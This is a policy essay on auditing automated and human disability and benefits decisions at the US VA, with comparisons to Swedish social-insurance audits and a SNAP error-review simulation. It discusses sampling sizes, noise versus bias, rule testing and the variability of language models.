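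The VA had also resisted adding to the contents of notices. When it wrote the 2019 regulation, it refused to list evidence that arrived too late for officials to consider. It said staff would have to read and describe these documents by hand, and claimants would begin to appeal over procedure instead of the substance of their claims. The concern about staff time is persuasive for late evidence, but much less so for the evidence behind an automated grant, because the software has already read those documents and established the facts. Once programmers have written the template, listing the documents in another letter takes almost no extra work.

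A correct payment therefore does not show that the VA decided the claim lawfully. Wrong payments and unlawful decisions do not deserve equal weight. An agency can treat wrong payments as more urgent and report the two rates separately, provided that its reviewers record both. VBA's checklist for automated claims did not cover whether decisions were lawful, so managers could not judge how much weight to give unlawful ones.

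### Code sheets and second signatures

The case for equal treatment is much weaker for code sheets. The National Veterans Legal Services Program's *How to Review a Record and Read a Rating Decision* (2025), a training handout, notes that the VA sends them only to claimants' representatives. Entries in the wrong order are a nuisance at worst, though a missing disability could mislead the next official who reads the sheet.

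The order of the entries breaches the manual, so under the same legal standard it is a fault whether a person or software made it. Under the test of equal harm it barely matters. A short program could check the order on every sheet, which would easily make detection equally likely for both routes, but probably no one would benefit. VBA should correct the template once and let its reviewers check other things. If staff can manage without a fixed order, the VA could delete the rule for both routes.

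The second signature is harder to apply to automated claims. The rule that one representative may not both prepare and authorize an award gives the VA a chance to catch mistakes. It also makes fraud more difficult, since an employee who could do both might pay a friend without anyone else seeing the file. When a claim is automated, no employee does either task, so the VA could comply with the rule's wording and still lose all of its protection.

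Having a second copy of the same program check each award would not help, because it would approve every award the first had prepared, including the wrong ones. A program that another team had written independently from the law might sometimes disagree, and those disagreements would be worth investigating. A person could also approve each award, but this would lose much of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

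When claims are automated, the people who can change the rules or the code still have the power to misdirect payments. Someone who could change a rule and put it into use alone could affect thousands of awards. The closest counterpart to a second signature is therefore a requirement that a different person test and approve each change before it takes effect. Having one office write the rules and another code them is useful, but it provides a second check only if one office examines the other's work.

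Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, give a more general reason to look beyond the individual file. When English courts review an official decision, they consider a process that starts before the decision and extends to its effects, and the paper applies the same approach to automated systems. It recommends keeping records of a system's commissioning, design, testing and use, and of any later investigation. It deals mainly with machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data, but notes that the approach could suit other algorithms. With such records, a reviewer of the survivors' software could find out who approved a rule about causes of death and what cases they had tested it on, which the finished decision alone would not show.

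### The end of the long-form narrative

An agency can make the automated and human routes more equal without improving letters or reading more decisions. It can instead remove a requirement from both, as the VA did when it dropped the long-form narrative.

The VA had good reasons for acting, although it looks bad that it did so in the month the auditors presented their findings. VA staff said officials often ignored the rule anyway. The notice law doesn't require a long explanation of why each document was persuasive. In a simple case, such as a death certificate that names a disease the VA had already linked to service, such an explanation would add little. More text can even make a decision harder to understand, and Cobbe and colleagues cite research on how too much information can hide what the reader needs.

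But a short narrative is adequate only if the survivor also gets a proper list of evidence and the findings in her favor. Most survivors with automated decisions got neither. The long narrative was the other place they might have learned how the VA reached its decision, and the VA dropped that narrative more than a year and a half before VBA's target date for correcting the letters.

The change ended a largely useless requirement for staff who already wrote complete notices, but it came too early for the automated route. The VA should have corrected the letters first. It must also still add an explanation when a case needs one, and the software still cannot identify those cases. VBA could send every claim with conflicting evidence to staff and check a sample of automated grants to confirm that none involved such evidence.

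### When an agency may drop a check

These cases suggest that an agency may drop a check on one route only if the fault it is meant to catch cannot arise there or if another check reliably catches it. The agency should have to show which condition applies, because claimants seldom have the information to prove that a missing check matters.

A fault "cannot arise" on a route only if the route's design rules it out and continues to do so when circumstances change. It is not enough that nobody has seen the fault. In the burial program that the VA Office of Inspector General audited in 2025, the software's rules stopped matching the law when Congress widened eligibility, although nobody had changed the code. An agency that has dropped a check should therefore reconsider that decision whenever the law, the application form or the software changes.

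The agency would also need evidence that the other check is reliable. It could plant known faults in test cases and count how many the check finds. If a program examined every outgoing letter and stopped any that lacked favorable findings, VBA could reasonably remove that question from the reviewers' checklist. It would still need people to confirm, for a sample of claims, that the findings in the letters were true. Appeals would not be a reliable substitute, because a survivor who receives the right amount has no reason to appeal.

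If neither condition holds, the agency can still argue that the requirement is pointless. It should then repeal the requirement openly for both routes and explain why, rather than keep it in the manual and not check it on one route. VBA cannot repeal the rule on favorable findings, because Congress wrote it into law.

VBA states that human variance "does not exist" in its automated system. That could justify leaving out questions whose only purpose is to detect differences between officials, but not the question about favorable findings, because the software omitted those findings from most of its letters with no official involved.

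## The argument that machines need less review because they do not vary

VBA brought up human variance in a single sentence of its response to VA OIG. An agency with any rules-based system could turn that sentence into a general argument for lighter review:

1. Checklists for staff decisions exist to find human variance.
2. A rules-based system has no human variance.
3. The agency can therefore drop those checks when software decides.

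VBA claimed less than this. It used human variance only to explain why its two checklists would never match, but that variance was the main reason it gave for treating the two routes differently.

### What staff checklists are for

Officials differ, and VBA could cite overrides of its own rating software as evidence. The software calculates disability ratings from fixed rules, and officials can override a result they think doesn't fit the evidence. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that 26,600 overrides concerned medical reexaminations or pyramiding, which means rating the same symptoms twice under different codes. About 9,900 of them, or 37 percent, were unwarranted or lacked a proper justification. In about 5,200 cases, the official should not have overridden the software.

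FedScoop's *VA OIG*, a news report on that audit, adds that no law, regulation or policy specified what a justification should include. VBA also did not regularly review overrides, so officials got no feedback on them. Under those conditions, officials will probably treat similar claims differently. Software that applies its rules without exceptions avoids this problem, although in this instance the faulty overrides cost only about $67,200 in improper payments and unnecessary examinations.

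The audit also contains evidence for letting officials depart from the rules. The auditors accepted the other 63 percent of the overrides for reexaminations and pyramiding, and they found that the overrides they reviewed in three more categories were warranted. Without an official, the software's result would have stood in all of those cases.

VBA's description of the staff checklists is harder to defend. To measure human variance, an agency has to give the same file to several officials and compare their answers. A quality reviewer instead compares one decision on one file with the law and the manual. If every official in Philadelphia left the favorable findings out of every letter, there would be no variance among them, but a reviewer using a proper checklist would still mark every letter wrong.

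Some checks make sense only for people. Pulling three cases a month for each employee helps a manager see who needs training, a purpose that has no equivalent for software. Whether someone gathered enough evidence before deciding may also depend a good deal on who handled the claim. But a question about the contents of the letter tests whether the VA obeyed the law. Although VBA may have written the question because officials forget things, the legal duty doesn't depend on why an item is missing.

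### When many officials make the same mistake

Some staff errors are systematic. In an audit of joint disabilities that VBA had rated as too mild for payment, the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, 2026) estimated that claims processors got 32,000 of 64,000 decisions wrong. About 12,000 of those errors led to underpayments, worth at least $45 million. The audit found that many processors had misunderstood how to apply key regulations on painful motion. Processors' decisions clearly varied, since half were right, but this shared misunderstanding caused many of the errors.

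The October 2026 audit of painful scar claims, which Military Times reported, found something similar. Bureaucracy Times' *VA Watchdog Finds $5.6 Million in Disability Overpayments* (2026) reports that the auditors sampled 70 grants and 60 requests for a higher rating. VBA's procedures generally required a physical sign of pain, such as tenderness during an examination, as well as the veteran's own account, but about 7,400 decisions lacked that evidence. The article also reports that processors told the auditors the medical examination form was confusing, and that the auditors agreed it did not clearly separate what veterans reported from what examiners found.

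In about 5,500 decisions, staff wrongly used several diagnostic codes for painful scars. The rating software already guarded against some duplicate ratings for other disabilities, but its protection for scars was inadequate until VBA added a warning in April 2026. VBA could fix both problems as it would fix a rule defect, by changing the form or the program once.

Software written by people who understood the joint regulations could have prevented most of VBA's 32,000 errors, but if those people had shared the processors' misunderstanding, the software could have repeated the mistake in all 64,000 decisions.

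### What fixed rules do not fix

The case for the software's consistency is stronger than the one VBA made. A program with fixed rules treats the thousandth claim of the day like the first if the data are the same. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans told Nieberg that he still supported automation after the survivors' audit because it offers faster, rules-based decisions.

Consistency also makes each test more informative. If a tester enters a death certificate that names pulmonary hypertension and the software wrongly accepts it, the tester knows how the software will treat every claim with the same data. An official who passes the same test may still make that mistake next week. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a law article on AI in government, Caputo (2026) makes the general point that agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. The work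 of oversight can then grow more slowly than the number of decisions. An agency that reads few individual files may therefore have done more checking than it seems, if it tested the rules thoroughly beforehand.

But a test result holds only while conditions stay the same. Caputo accepts this and proposes that agencies follow new procedures whenever a system update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. That requirement would be sensible, but it would not have caught the fault in the VA's burial program, which kept running the same code after the law changed.

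The software applies its rules identically each time, but it applies them to information that people recorded in different ways. One doctor writes "hypertension" on a death certificate, another writes "high blood pressure," and a third writes "HTN." As a result, one widow may receive a grant in two days while another, whose husband died of the same disease, waits for staff. A faint scan or an outdated marriage record can have the same effect.

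VBA's reviewers checked whether the software had extracted data incorrectly. This check can catch a misread word, but not an error in the document itself or a relevant document that the software never processed.

Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. Dayton Daily News' *VA's disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars* describes a benefits calculator that the VA discontinued in October 2024. The inspector general's team investigated a complaint and confirmed that the calculator gave wrong results for the disability scenarios in the complaint and several others. An older calculator that the VA kept worked correctly. Finding the disagreement required someone to enter those scenarios into both calculators, which anyone could have done.

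One advantage of software is that an agency needs to find a constant fault only once, but the agency still has to recognize and repair it. VBA's own analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists before the survivors' software went into use, and the software was still producing them years later.

### Noise and bias

Removing variance reduces error by an amount that a simple formula can describe. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain it in *Noise* (2021), a book about why people who judge the same case reach different answers. They divide error into two parts. Bias is the average error, and it need not involve prejudice. Noise is the scatter of the individual errors around that average, measured as a standard deviation. The two combine as follows:

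**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

The formula works because each error is the bias plus that decision's difference from the average. These differences sum to zero, so squaring and averaging the errors leaves only the squared bias and the average squared difference.

Suppose a widow should receive $1,000 a month. Half of the officials would award her $980 and the other half $1,140. Their errors are −$20 and +$140, so the bias is $60 and the noise is $80. The mean squared error is 3,600 + 6,400, or 10,000.

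Now suppose that software replaces the officials and awards $1,060 every time. This removes their noise but keeps their bias, so the mean squared error falls to 3,600. This large improvement is the best reason to automate a decision that officials make inconsistently. But if the programmers misread a rule and the software awards $1,100 every time, the mean squared error is 10,000 again, and the software is by this measure no more accurate than the officials, despite being perfectly consistent.

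*Noise* also explains why the remaining errors are harder to notice. It compares judgments to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target can see how widely the shots are scattered but not how far they are from the bull's-eye. Similarly, if one official awards the widow $980 and another awards $1,140, a manager knows that at least one of them is wrong without working out the correct amount. If the software awards $1,100 twice, comparing the awards won't reveal the error, and someone has to calculate from the law that she should get $1,000.

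Automation removes the errors that an agency could find by comparing its decisions with one another, so the agency can find the remaining errors only by checking decisions against the law. VBA's checklist for automated claims was weakest on that check. If the absence of human variance justifies changing a checklist, the change should be to drop questions about consistency and ask more about legal content.

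The formula has limits as a guide for benefits. It counts a $100 underpayment the same as a $100 overpayment, although the underpayment may badly hurt a poor claimant. Squaring also makes one $1,000 error count as much as a hundred $100 errors. And the formula can't account for a missing favorable finding, which has no obvious size.

### Two sets of 500 errors

A larger example makes the practical differences clearer. Suppose that staff decide 10,000 claims and software decides another 10,000 with the same mix of cases. Each makes 500 errors, and every error overpays someone by $1,000. The staff errors are scattered at random, so any claim has a 5 percent chance of going wrong. The software errors all come from one rule that accepts an unrelated disease, as happened with pulmonary hypertension, so the software gets all 500 claims involving that disease wrong.

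The mean squared error is 50,000 for both the staff and the software. About 95 percent of the staff's error is noise, because officials who decided the same claim many times would usually get it right. The software's error is all bias, because it would get the same 9,500 claims right and the same 500 wrong every time.

A random sample of 100 decisions will contain about five wrong ones whether staff or software made them, but reviewers may not recognize the errors equally well. If the checklist leaves out a fifth of common mistakes, reviewers will still recognize roughly four in five staff errors, because staff make many kinds of mistake. The software makes only one kind, so reviewers will recognize either all of its errors or none. If the checklist omits that kind, a larger sample won't help. Covering many kinds of mistake therefore matters more in a checklist for software than in one for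 staff.

The five software errors share a cause, whereas the five staff errors may each have a different one, such as a misread date or a typing mistake. Once a reviewer notices the shared cause, a programmer can reproduce the fault with a test claim and trace it to the rule. But this works only if the agency has kept the extracted data and a record of which version of the rules was in force. Without them, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the fault was in the rule or the scan.

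The automated error is easier to repair. After correcting the five staff errors, the agency still has about 495 others and no easy way to find them. If reading a file takes half an hour, reading the other 9,900 would take 4,950 hours. With the automated system, the agency can search the files for the disease, reread 500 of them in 250 hours and change one rule to stop the error from recurring. VBA did something similar when staff rechecked about 5,600 burial claims.

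Software saves a great deal of work in repairing faults, but nearly all of the saving comes after somebody has found the fault. If an agency looks for faults less because they are easy to repair, it may never find them.

The number of scattered errors is also easier to predict. If each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, staff will make between about 455 and 545 errors in 19 years out of 20, and last year's error rate is then a good guide to this year's. The number of software errors depends on how many claims trigger the faulty rule, and a new law could raise it from zero to several thousand in a day. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of software's reliability once the law, the forms or the mix of claims has changed. The joint-disability audit suggests that staff errors may not be independent either.

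### Why the error rates cannot settle the matter

VA OIG's recent audits make it tempting to ask whether staff or software is more accurate.

| Decisions | Who decided | Decisions with any fault | Decisions with a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors' grants | Software | Nearly all | About 5 percent, at least 2 percent |
| Painful scars | Staff | 38 percent | About 5 percent of the sample; auditors' minimum for all decisions, 2 percent |
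| Joint disabilities rated too mild for payment | Staff | 50 percent | 19 percent |

The error rates do not reliably compare the software with staff, although they make the software look far worse on faults of any kind and about as good or better on payments. Deciding how much a scar hurts requires medical judgment, while most survivors' grants depend on a recorded cause of death and proof of a family relationship. The auditors also counted different things as faults. They examined code sheets and the wording of letters for the survivors' software, but mainly the ratings themselves for scars and joints. They may also have picked scars and joints because they expected to find mistakes there, in which case the rates would overstate how often staff make mistakes in general.

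Comparing staff and software on the same benefit would remove some of these problems, but the two would still decide different kinds of claims. The software for survivors' benefits decides the claims that satisfy all its rules and passes the rest to staff. Suppose staff would make errors in 2 percent of simple claims and 15 percent of difficult ones. If software takes over the simple claims and makes errors in 3 percent of them, the office's records will show an error rate of 3 percent for software and 15 percent for staff, even though staff would have made fewer errors on the simple claims.

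The VA's published statistics on disability claims do not distinguish between errors made by people and errors made by its Automated Decision Support tool, which gathers and summarizes evidence for officials. The VA introduced the tool in December 2021. According to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, senior officials who reviewed disputed decisions sent back about 23 percent of them in fiscal year 2021 and 35 percent in fiscal year 2026. Recorded errors in gathering evidence rose from more than 66,000 to over 329,000.

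The VA told the reporters that it had no evidence that the tool caused errors. It attributed the increase to a fourfold rise in the number of denials that veterans disputed in this way. That rise could explain the larger number of errors, but not by itself the larger share of decisions sent back. Factors other than the tool could also explain that share. GAO's chief scientist told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that the 2022 PACT Act had increased the workload and made it more complicated to decide when payments should start (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). Staff may have made more mistakes for that reason alone.

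A better comparison would have both the software and officials decide the same claims. VBA could take a random set of claims that its software had granted, remove the results and have officials decide them again. Separate reviewers would then check both sets of decisions against the law, without knowing which set came from the software. If two officials decided each claim independently, VBA could also measure how much human decisions vary and how much of that variance the software had removed.

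VA OIG has already established what the law and the manual required in 160 survivors' claims. Giving those files to staff would show fairly clearly whether people write better letters than the software does. The files include only nine wrong payments, which is too few to compare payment accuracy precisely.

It may soon be hard to compare disability claims decided with and without the evidence tool. KSL reports that the VA plans to use the tool on 90 percent of all claims by the end of 2027. After that, officials will decide few claims without it, and those few will probably be unusual. The VA could begin now by recording whether each error started with the tool or with a person.

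### Language models vary too

A language model's answers can change with the wording of a question, so the claim that software doesn't vary is wrong for language models. An agency needs the right answer no matter how a doctor or claimant phrases the facts.

Small error rates add up quickly when every answer has to be right. A system with a 97 percent chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right only about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). This is only an illustration, because real models' mistakes probably cluster in particular questions, but it shows why passing a test once is much weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a fixed rule.

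An agency can freeze the model's version and switch off the randomness in its answers, so that identical input nearly always produces identical output. This helps, but no two claim files are identical. A model might grant a claim containing the term "hypertension" and reject the same claim if the term is "high blood pressure." Reviewers can test for this by giving the model the same claim several times with harmless changes, such as different wording or a different order of documents. Any difference in the answers is noise, which reviewers can detect without working out which answer is right. They must still check consistent answers against the law.

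VBA's reasoning would then support more review. If staff checklists exist to find variance, an agency that uses a language model to prepare or make decisions needs similar checks for the model.

The VA already uses AI for some of the preparation. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* reports that AI fills out the toxic exposure memos that officials need to determine eligibility under the PACT Act. If such a tool gave different answers for veterans with the same service history, two careful officials could reach different decisions because they relied on its memos.

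Generative AI, which produces text or other content, could automate more of the claims process. According to Thomas, the VA has reported that the technology will be able to automate document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication. Thomas warned that such systems remain largely "black boxes" because even their designers may not fully understand how they produce their results, which could make it harder for the VA to detect errors or misuse. GAO has also found that identifying who is accountable for a decision can be difficult, which could complicate a veteran's appeal. Thomas based the warning on GAO's earlier work on generative AI, not on tests of claims software.

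Lack of transparency probably hinders the diagnosis of errors more than their detection. A reviewer can see that a letter omits the favorable findings without knowing how a model wrote it. But if a language model had made the 500 errors among 10,000 claims, they might look as scattered as staff errors and still share a cause that nobody could find by reading a rule. The agency could search for claims affected by a faulty disease rule, but not for claims affected by this kind of cause. It could ask the model to explain its decisions, as it would ask an official, but the explanation might be plausible and still not match how the model had reached its answer.

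Repairs to a language model are also riskier. A programmer who corrects one fixed rule can usually work out which claims the change will affect. New instructions for a language model may correct the 500 errors but introduce others in claims the model used to get right. The agency would have to retest those claims after every change, including updates by the model's supplier. Caputo's proposal to require new procedures after a material change is especially important for language models, because the agency may not be able to tell from an update whether the change is material.

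## How many automated decisions to check, and which ones

When an agency reviews a sample of its software's decisions, it should first aim to see every serious fault at least once. If the software follows fixed rules, one clear example may be enough for a programmer to find the faulty rule. Finding one example also takes fewer cases than measuring precisely how common the fault is.

### The chance of finding a fault once

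Suppose a rule defect affects a share *p* of all claims, and reviewers draw *n* claims at random. Each claim has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance that all *n* are free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one faulty claim is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A defect in 0.5 percent of claims would affect about 41 of the 8,119 survivors' grants. If reviewers drew 160 grants at random, as many as VA OIG examined, their chance of including at least one of the 41 would be 1 − 0.995¹⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. They would need to draw about 598 for a 95 percent chance.

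| Share of claims with the fault | Chance that 160 random cases include one | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 80 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 55 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 15 percent | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the share gives nearly the same numbers as the last column. By the same calculation, if reviewers find no example of a fault in 160 random cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that it affects less than about 1.9 percent of claims, which could still mean 150 survivors' grants.

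The size of the program hardly affects how many decisions need review. For 8,119 grants, a small correction to the formula lowers the number from 598 to about 570, and for 9 million decisions it stays at 598. A rule such as "review 1 percent of decisions" therefore makes little sense for this purpose. It would give the survivors' program 81 reviews and a one-in-three chance of finding the defect, while requiring 90,000 reviews in a program with 9 million decisions.

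VBA's burial report for March 2023 covered 45 claims, which would give a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 0.5 percent of claims. At that pace, reviewers would reach 598 cases in a little over 13 months. They could pool the months only if the rules, the law and the mix of claims had stayed the same, and the software would keep making the error in the meantime. It would be better to review several hundred decisions soon after a launch or major change, and fewer once those have turned out well.

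Measuring an error rate takes more work. VA OIG notes that each additional case improves precision less than the one before. Halving the margin of error generally takes four times as many cases, so the auditors would have needed roughly 640 to halve the wide range around their estimate of wrong payments.

### Faults that a larger sample will not find

These figures hold only if reviewers recognize the fault whenever they see it. If they recognize it half the time, the share of cases in which they would record it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, and they need about 1,197 cases instead of 598. If they never recognize it, they will not record it however many cases they check.

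About 88 percent of the automated letters were missing favorable findings, so a reviewer checking for them would have had a nearly 99 percent chance of noticing the fault after reading two random letters. VBA's checklist left out that question, so its reviewers could have read all 8,119 grants without recording the fault.

An agency can find faults that its checklist misses by having a few people who know the law read complete files without the checklist and write down anything that seems wrong. These readers should not be the people who wrote the rules. If a fault affects a tenth of all claims, a random sample of thirty files has a 96 percent chance of including at least one example. Anything the readers find can be added to the checklist as a new question, and it is then worth paying to check a larger sample.

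### Testing each path through the rules

If the software follows fixed rules, an agency can also test it directly. Testers invent a claim for each path through the rules, meaning each possible sequence of answers to questions such as "Is the claimant the surviving spouse?" They then work out the correct result for each claim from the law and compare it with the software's result.

The survivors' software sends a claim to staff as soon as it fails a rule, so ten yes-or-no rules applied in sequence would lead to only eleven outcomes, one grant and ten transfers to staff, even though ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 1,024 ways. More than eleven tests are needed because a single rule may accept many diseases or several kinds of proof. Testers should try each of these, along with near misses such as pulmonary hypertension and dates just before and after a deadline.

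Path testing works equally well for common and rare situations. If one claim in 10,000 follows a certain path, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 random cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while a tester needs only one invented claim. This is the best reason to check fewer individual decisions. Once the software has passed a test for every path, reading hundreds of grants to see whether it applied its rules correctly adds little.

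That reduction is reasonable only if someone other than the rule-writers worked out the correct results and the agency repeats the tests after every relevant change. It doesn't apply to language models, which have no list of paths to test.

Testers who take their list of paths from the code will also miss any path that the programmers forgot. The burial software had no rule for sending newly eligible claims to staff, so the code contained no such path to test. Testers therefore need a second list, made up of situations drawn from the law.

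Path tests also use clean data, which real claims often lack. In *Striking the Balance*, a law article on automated social security in Sweden, Enqvist (2023) warns that even small inaccuracies in the data can make a rule-based system decide wrongly. Enqvist separates factual accuracy from "structural accuracy", which means that the data are in a form the software can use. A death certificate that says "HTN" (hypertension) may be factually accurate but unusable by the software.

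One safeguard is to interrupt an automated decision when data are missing or have a low reliability score, as the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's systems can, according to Enqvist. Even the dental care subsidy, which the agency decides automatically about 99 percent of the time, has such stops. Testers should check them by submitting an application with a missing date or an unreadable certificate. Reviewers should still compare a random sample of real documents with the data the software took from them, however well the rules have performed.

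### Drawing more cases from rare paths

If the software records which path each claim took, reviewers can draw more cases from the rare paths than a simple random sample would include. VA OIG did something similar with hypertension claims, sampling 80 of them when a simple random sample of 160 claims would have included about 19. If a fault affected 3 percent of hypertension claims, checking 80 instead of 19 would raise the chance of finding it from about 44 to 91 percent.

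The other claims then get less attention. The auditors examined 80 of them instead of about 141, which lowers the chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent of those claims from 76 to 55 percent. Sampling rare paths more heavily therefore redistributes the work but does not by itself justify reducing the total. An agency can reasonably check fewer cases from a common path if that path has passed its tests and earlier samples found no errors. It should still check some at random, and it has to weight the results before publishing an overall error rate.

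### Retesting after a change

The agency should keep its invented claims and the correct result for each. When programmers change the code, they can rerun them all in minutes and look for results that changed but should not have. They can also run last year's real claims through the old and new versions, so that officials need to read only the claims with different results.

When the law changes, lawyers first have to revise the correct results and add claims for any newly eligible group. Testers then run the unchanged software, and the tests it fails show which rules need rewriting. If VBA had done this before the burial law took effect in January 2023, it would probably have found the problem before it wrongly denied any family's claim. VBA's reviews of the survivors' software after each enhancement can't replace this testing, because a new law wouldn't trigger a review unless the code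 also changed.

An agency that skips the retest should go back to the larger sample it would use for a new system.

### Rerunning past claims

Once someone finds a defect, the agency can correct the rule, rerun the stored data from every past claim and list the claims whose results change. Officials can then examine those claims and pay what the agency owes, including to people whose claims were never sampled.

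Rerunning past decisions under a corrected rule works only if the stored data includes what that rule needs. If the software had saved only the word "hypertension" from each death certificate, a corrected rule could not pick out the cases of pulmonary hypertension, and VBA would have to scan the certificates again. The ability to rerun decisions is no reason to sample fewer of them, because someone must first find the defect.

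However, an agency with an independent source of data can use mass recalculation to look for unknown faults. Swedish auditors did this in 2026, six years after warning that agencies knew too little about whether their automated decisions were correct.

### What Swedish auditors found in 2020 and 2026

Sweden's general child allowance has been fully automated since 1979, according to Enqvist. By 2019, automated decisions were the norm in much of the country's central government. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) covers 13 agencies that reported 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them (82 percent) without an official's involvement, and none of the decisions used AI.

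The Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. People got decisions faster, and administrative costs did not rise. Treatment also became more consistent, since every case went through the same automatic checks. The agencies worked systematically to keep their computer systems working properly, but did little to find out whether the fully automated decisions were correct. The office recommended that all three agencies start checking this.

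The Swedish National Audit Office examined the Social Insurance Agency again in *Determining the SGI* (2026). The SGI is an estimate of a person's annual earnings, which the agency uses to calculate sickness benefit, parental benefit and several other payments. The agency makes about 9 million SGI decisions a year. In about 7.5 million of them, it reuses an earlier figure after only limited checks.

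The auditors tested these figures by recalculating them from data on employees' contracted pay, most of which came directly from employers' payroll systems. According to the audit office's full Swedish report (Riksrevisionen, *Fastställande av SGI*, 2026), when people had supplied new income details, about four in five figures were within 5 percent of the auditors' own. The rest were too high about as often as too low.

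The older a reused figure was, the less accurate it was. For figures at least three years old, the auditors measured a systematic deviation of almost 40 percent, and most of the mismatched figures were too low, typically by 5 to 20 percent. Many people had confirmed that their old details still applied even though their income had changed. The auditors estimated that in about 40,000 decisions a year, people probably received less than they should have.

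The payroll data cover one month and can miss circumstances the agency knows about, so a mismatch in a single case does not prove an error. The auditors therefore looked for groups whose mismatches were mainly in one direction. Such a recalculation can show an agency where to look, but an official would still have to examine a person's file before changing a payment.

Earlier reviews had found that the automated checks in the SGI process worked as intended. But neither the agency's internal auditors nor Riksrevisionen could find any follow-up that measured the risk of error in the 7.5 million decisions until the agency prepared a risk analysis during the audit. The most relevant earlier check had ended in 2014. The agency had evidently not applied the 2020 recommendation to this part of its work.

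The time needed to review a sample is unlikely to explain the gap. If each case took two hours, including a call to the employer, 598 cases would take about 1,200 hours. Reviewers would have to ask what the person currently earned, because comparing the decision with the file would only show that the software had correctly reused a figure the claimant had confirmed, even if it was out of date.

In a statistical appendix, Riksrevisionen compared decisions for which people had supplied new income details. Fully automated decisions had about 2.4 times the odds of matching the payroll calculation, after adjustment for factors such as part-time work and hourly pay. Software gets the simpler cases, and the adjustment may not fully account for that. Still, automation itself was not the weakness, and the agency has good reason to check these decisions lightly and spend the time on decisions based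 on old figures, taking the largest samples where the figures are oldest.

### A simulation of error checks in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income American households buy food. State officials decide the claims, and in some states an experienced colleague checks selected ones before payment. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation study from November, compares ways of choosing which claims to check. The study concerns decisions by people, but an agency that wanted to check automated grants before paying them would also have to choose which ones to check.

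States have a new financial reason to reduce payment errors. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, as a percentage of the benefits it issues. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 percent or more must pay at least 5 percent of its benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full.

The simulation used federal quality control data. Every month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors reexamine each case and interview the household again. They record the cause of each error, with separate codes for programming errors, data entry errors and faulty mass changes made by computer. Chohlas-Wood trained a statistical risk model on cases from 2022 and 2023 and tested the methods of choosing which cases to review on cases from 2024. The model ranked households by how likely they were to have an error but did not locate the error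 within the case.

In the AI-based method, a language model would compare the documents in each file with the official's entries and calculations, then flag specific discrepancies. The study simulated this method without having a model read any files. The simulation started from the errors that auditors had recorded and assumed that AI would flag 80 percent of those visible in the documents. It also added enough false alarms that only 80 percent of the flags were correct.

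| Way of choosing | Reviewer's task | Assumed time and chance of correcting an error | Jurisdictions brought below 6 percent, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Search selected parts of the riskiest cases | 10 minutes per part, 50 percent | 25 |
| AI flags | Check each flagged discrepancy | 5 minutes per flag, 80 percent | 19 |
| Both | Check flags in order of risk, then search cases without flags | As above for each task | 26 |

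In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined method, which took less time in 22 of them. In California, AI flags quickly brought the rate below 6 percent, while risk scores took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags before reaching the target because too many of the errors left no trace in the documents. For example, comparing documents will not reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

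Much of the cost advantage of checking flags comes from the assumptions. A reviewer can check 12 flags an hour, and if 80 percent are correct and the reviewer fixes 80 percent of those, that makes nearly eight corrections. In the same hour, the reviewer can search only six parts of ordinary cases and would correct at most three errors, even if every part contained one.

The combined method's advantage shrinks under assumptions less favorable to AI, but doesn't disappear. Risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method if ordinary searches succeed 80 percent of the time, and 4.2 times as much if checking a flag takes ten minutes. Chohlas-Wood changed these assumptions one at a time, so the gap could be smaller if several were wrong together.

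The cost figures cover only the state's share of reviewers' labor, at $30 an hour. They leave out building the AI system, connecting it to state computers, and the time officials spend correcting errors. For methods that included ordinary searches, the simulation also used hindsight to pick the best set of case parts to search. The public data exclude households that turned out to be ineligible, which makes most states' starting error rates lower than the official ones and the target easier to reach.

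The results support a trial of AI flags more than a cut in review. Chohlas-Wood suggests first comparing the flags with human assessments of the same cases, then measuring how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve them in their normal work. For automated decisions, flags might have another advantage over risk scores. A risk model is trained on past errors, so it is likely to miss a defect that a new law just created, whereas a language model given the new policy could flag a grant that conflicts with it.

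### Why some cases must still be random

The risk model could learn where errors occur because states had audited cases at random. Without a random sample, an agency can't tell whether its method of choosing cases to review works. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate encountered this problem in *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a report on compensation for employers with high sick-pay costs. The Social Insurance Agency selected a small number of claims for manual review using a profile it considered accurate.

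Most of the selected claims were refused, but the most common reason was that the employer had not answered a request for more information, which does not show that the claim was wrong. The agency had drawn no random sample for comparison, so the inspectorate found the profile difficult to evaluate.

Targeting can also be unfair to the people it selects. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the same agency stopped using a machine-learning model that flagged people for fraud investigations, after journalists published a joint investigation and the data protection authority intervened. If reviewers look mainly at one group, they will find more errors in that group even when its error rate is no higher than other groups'.

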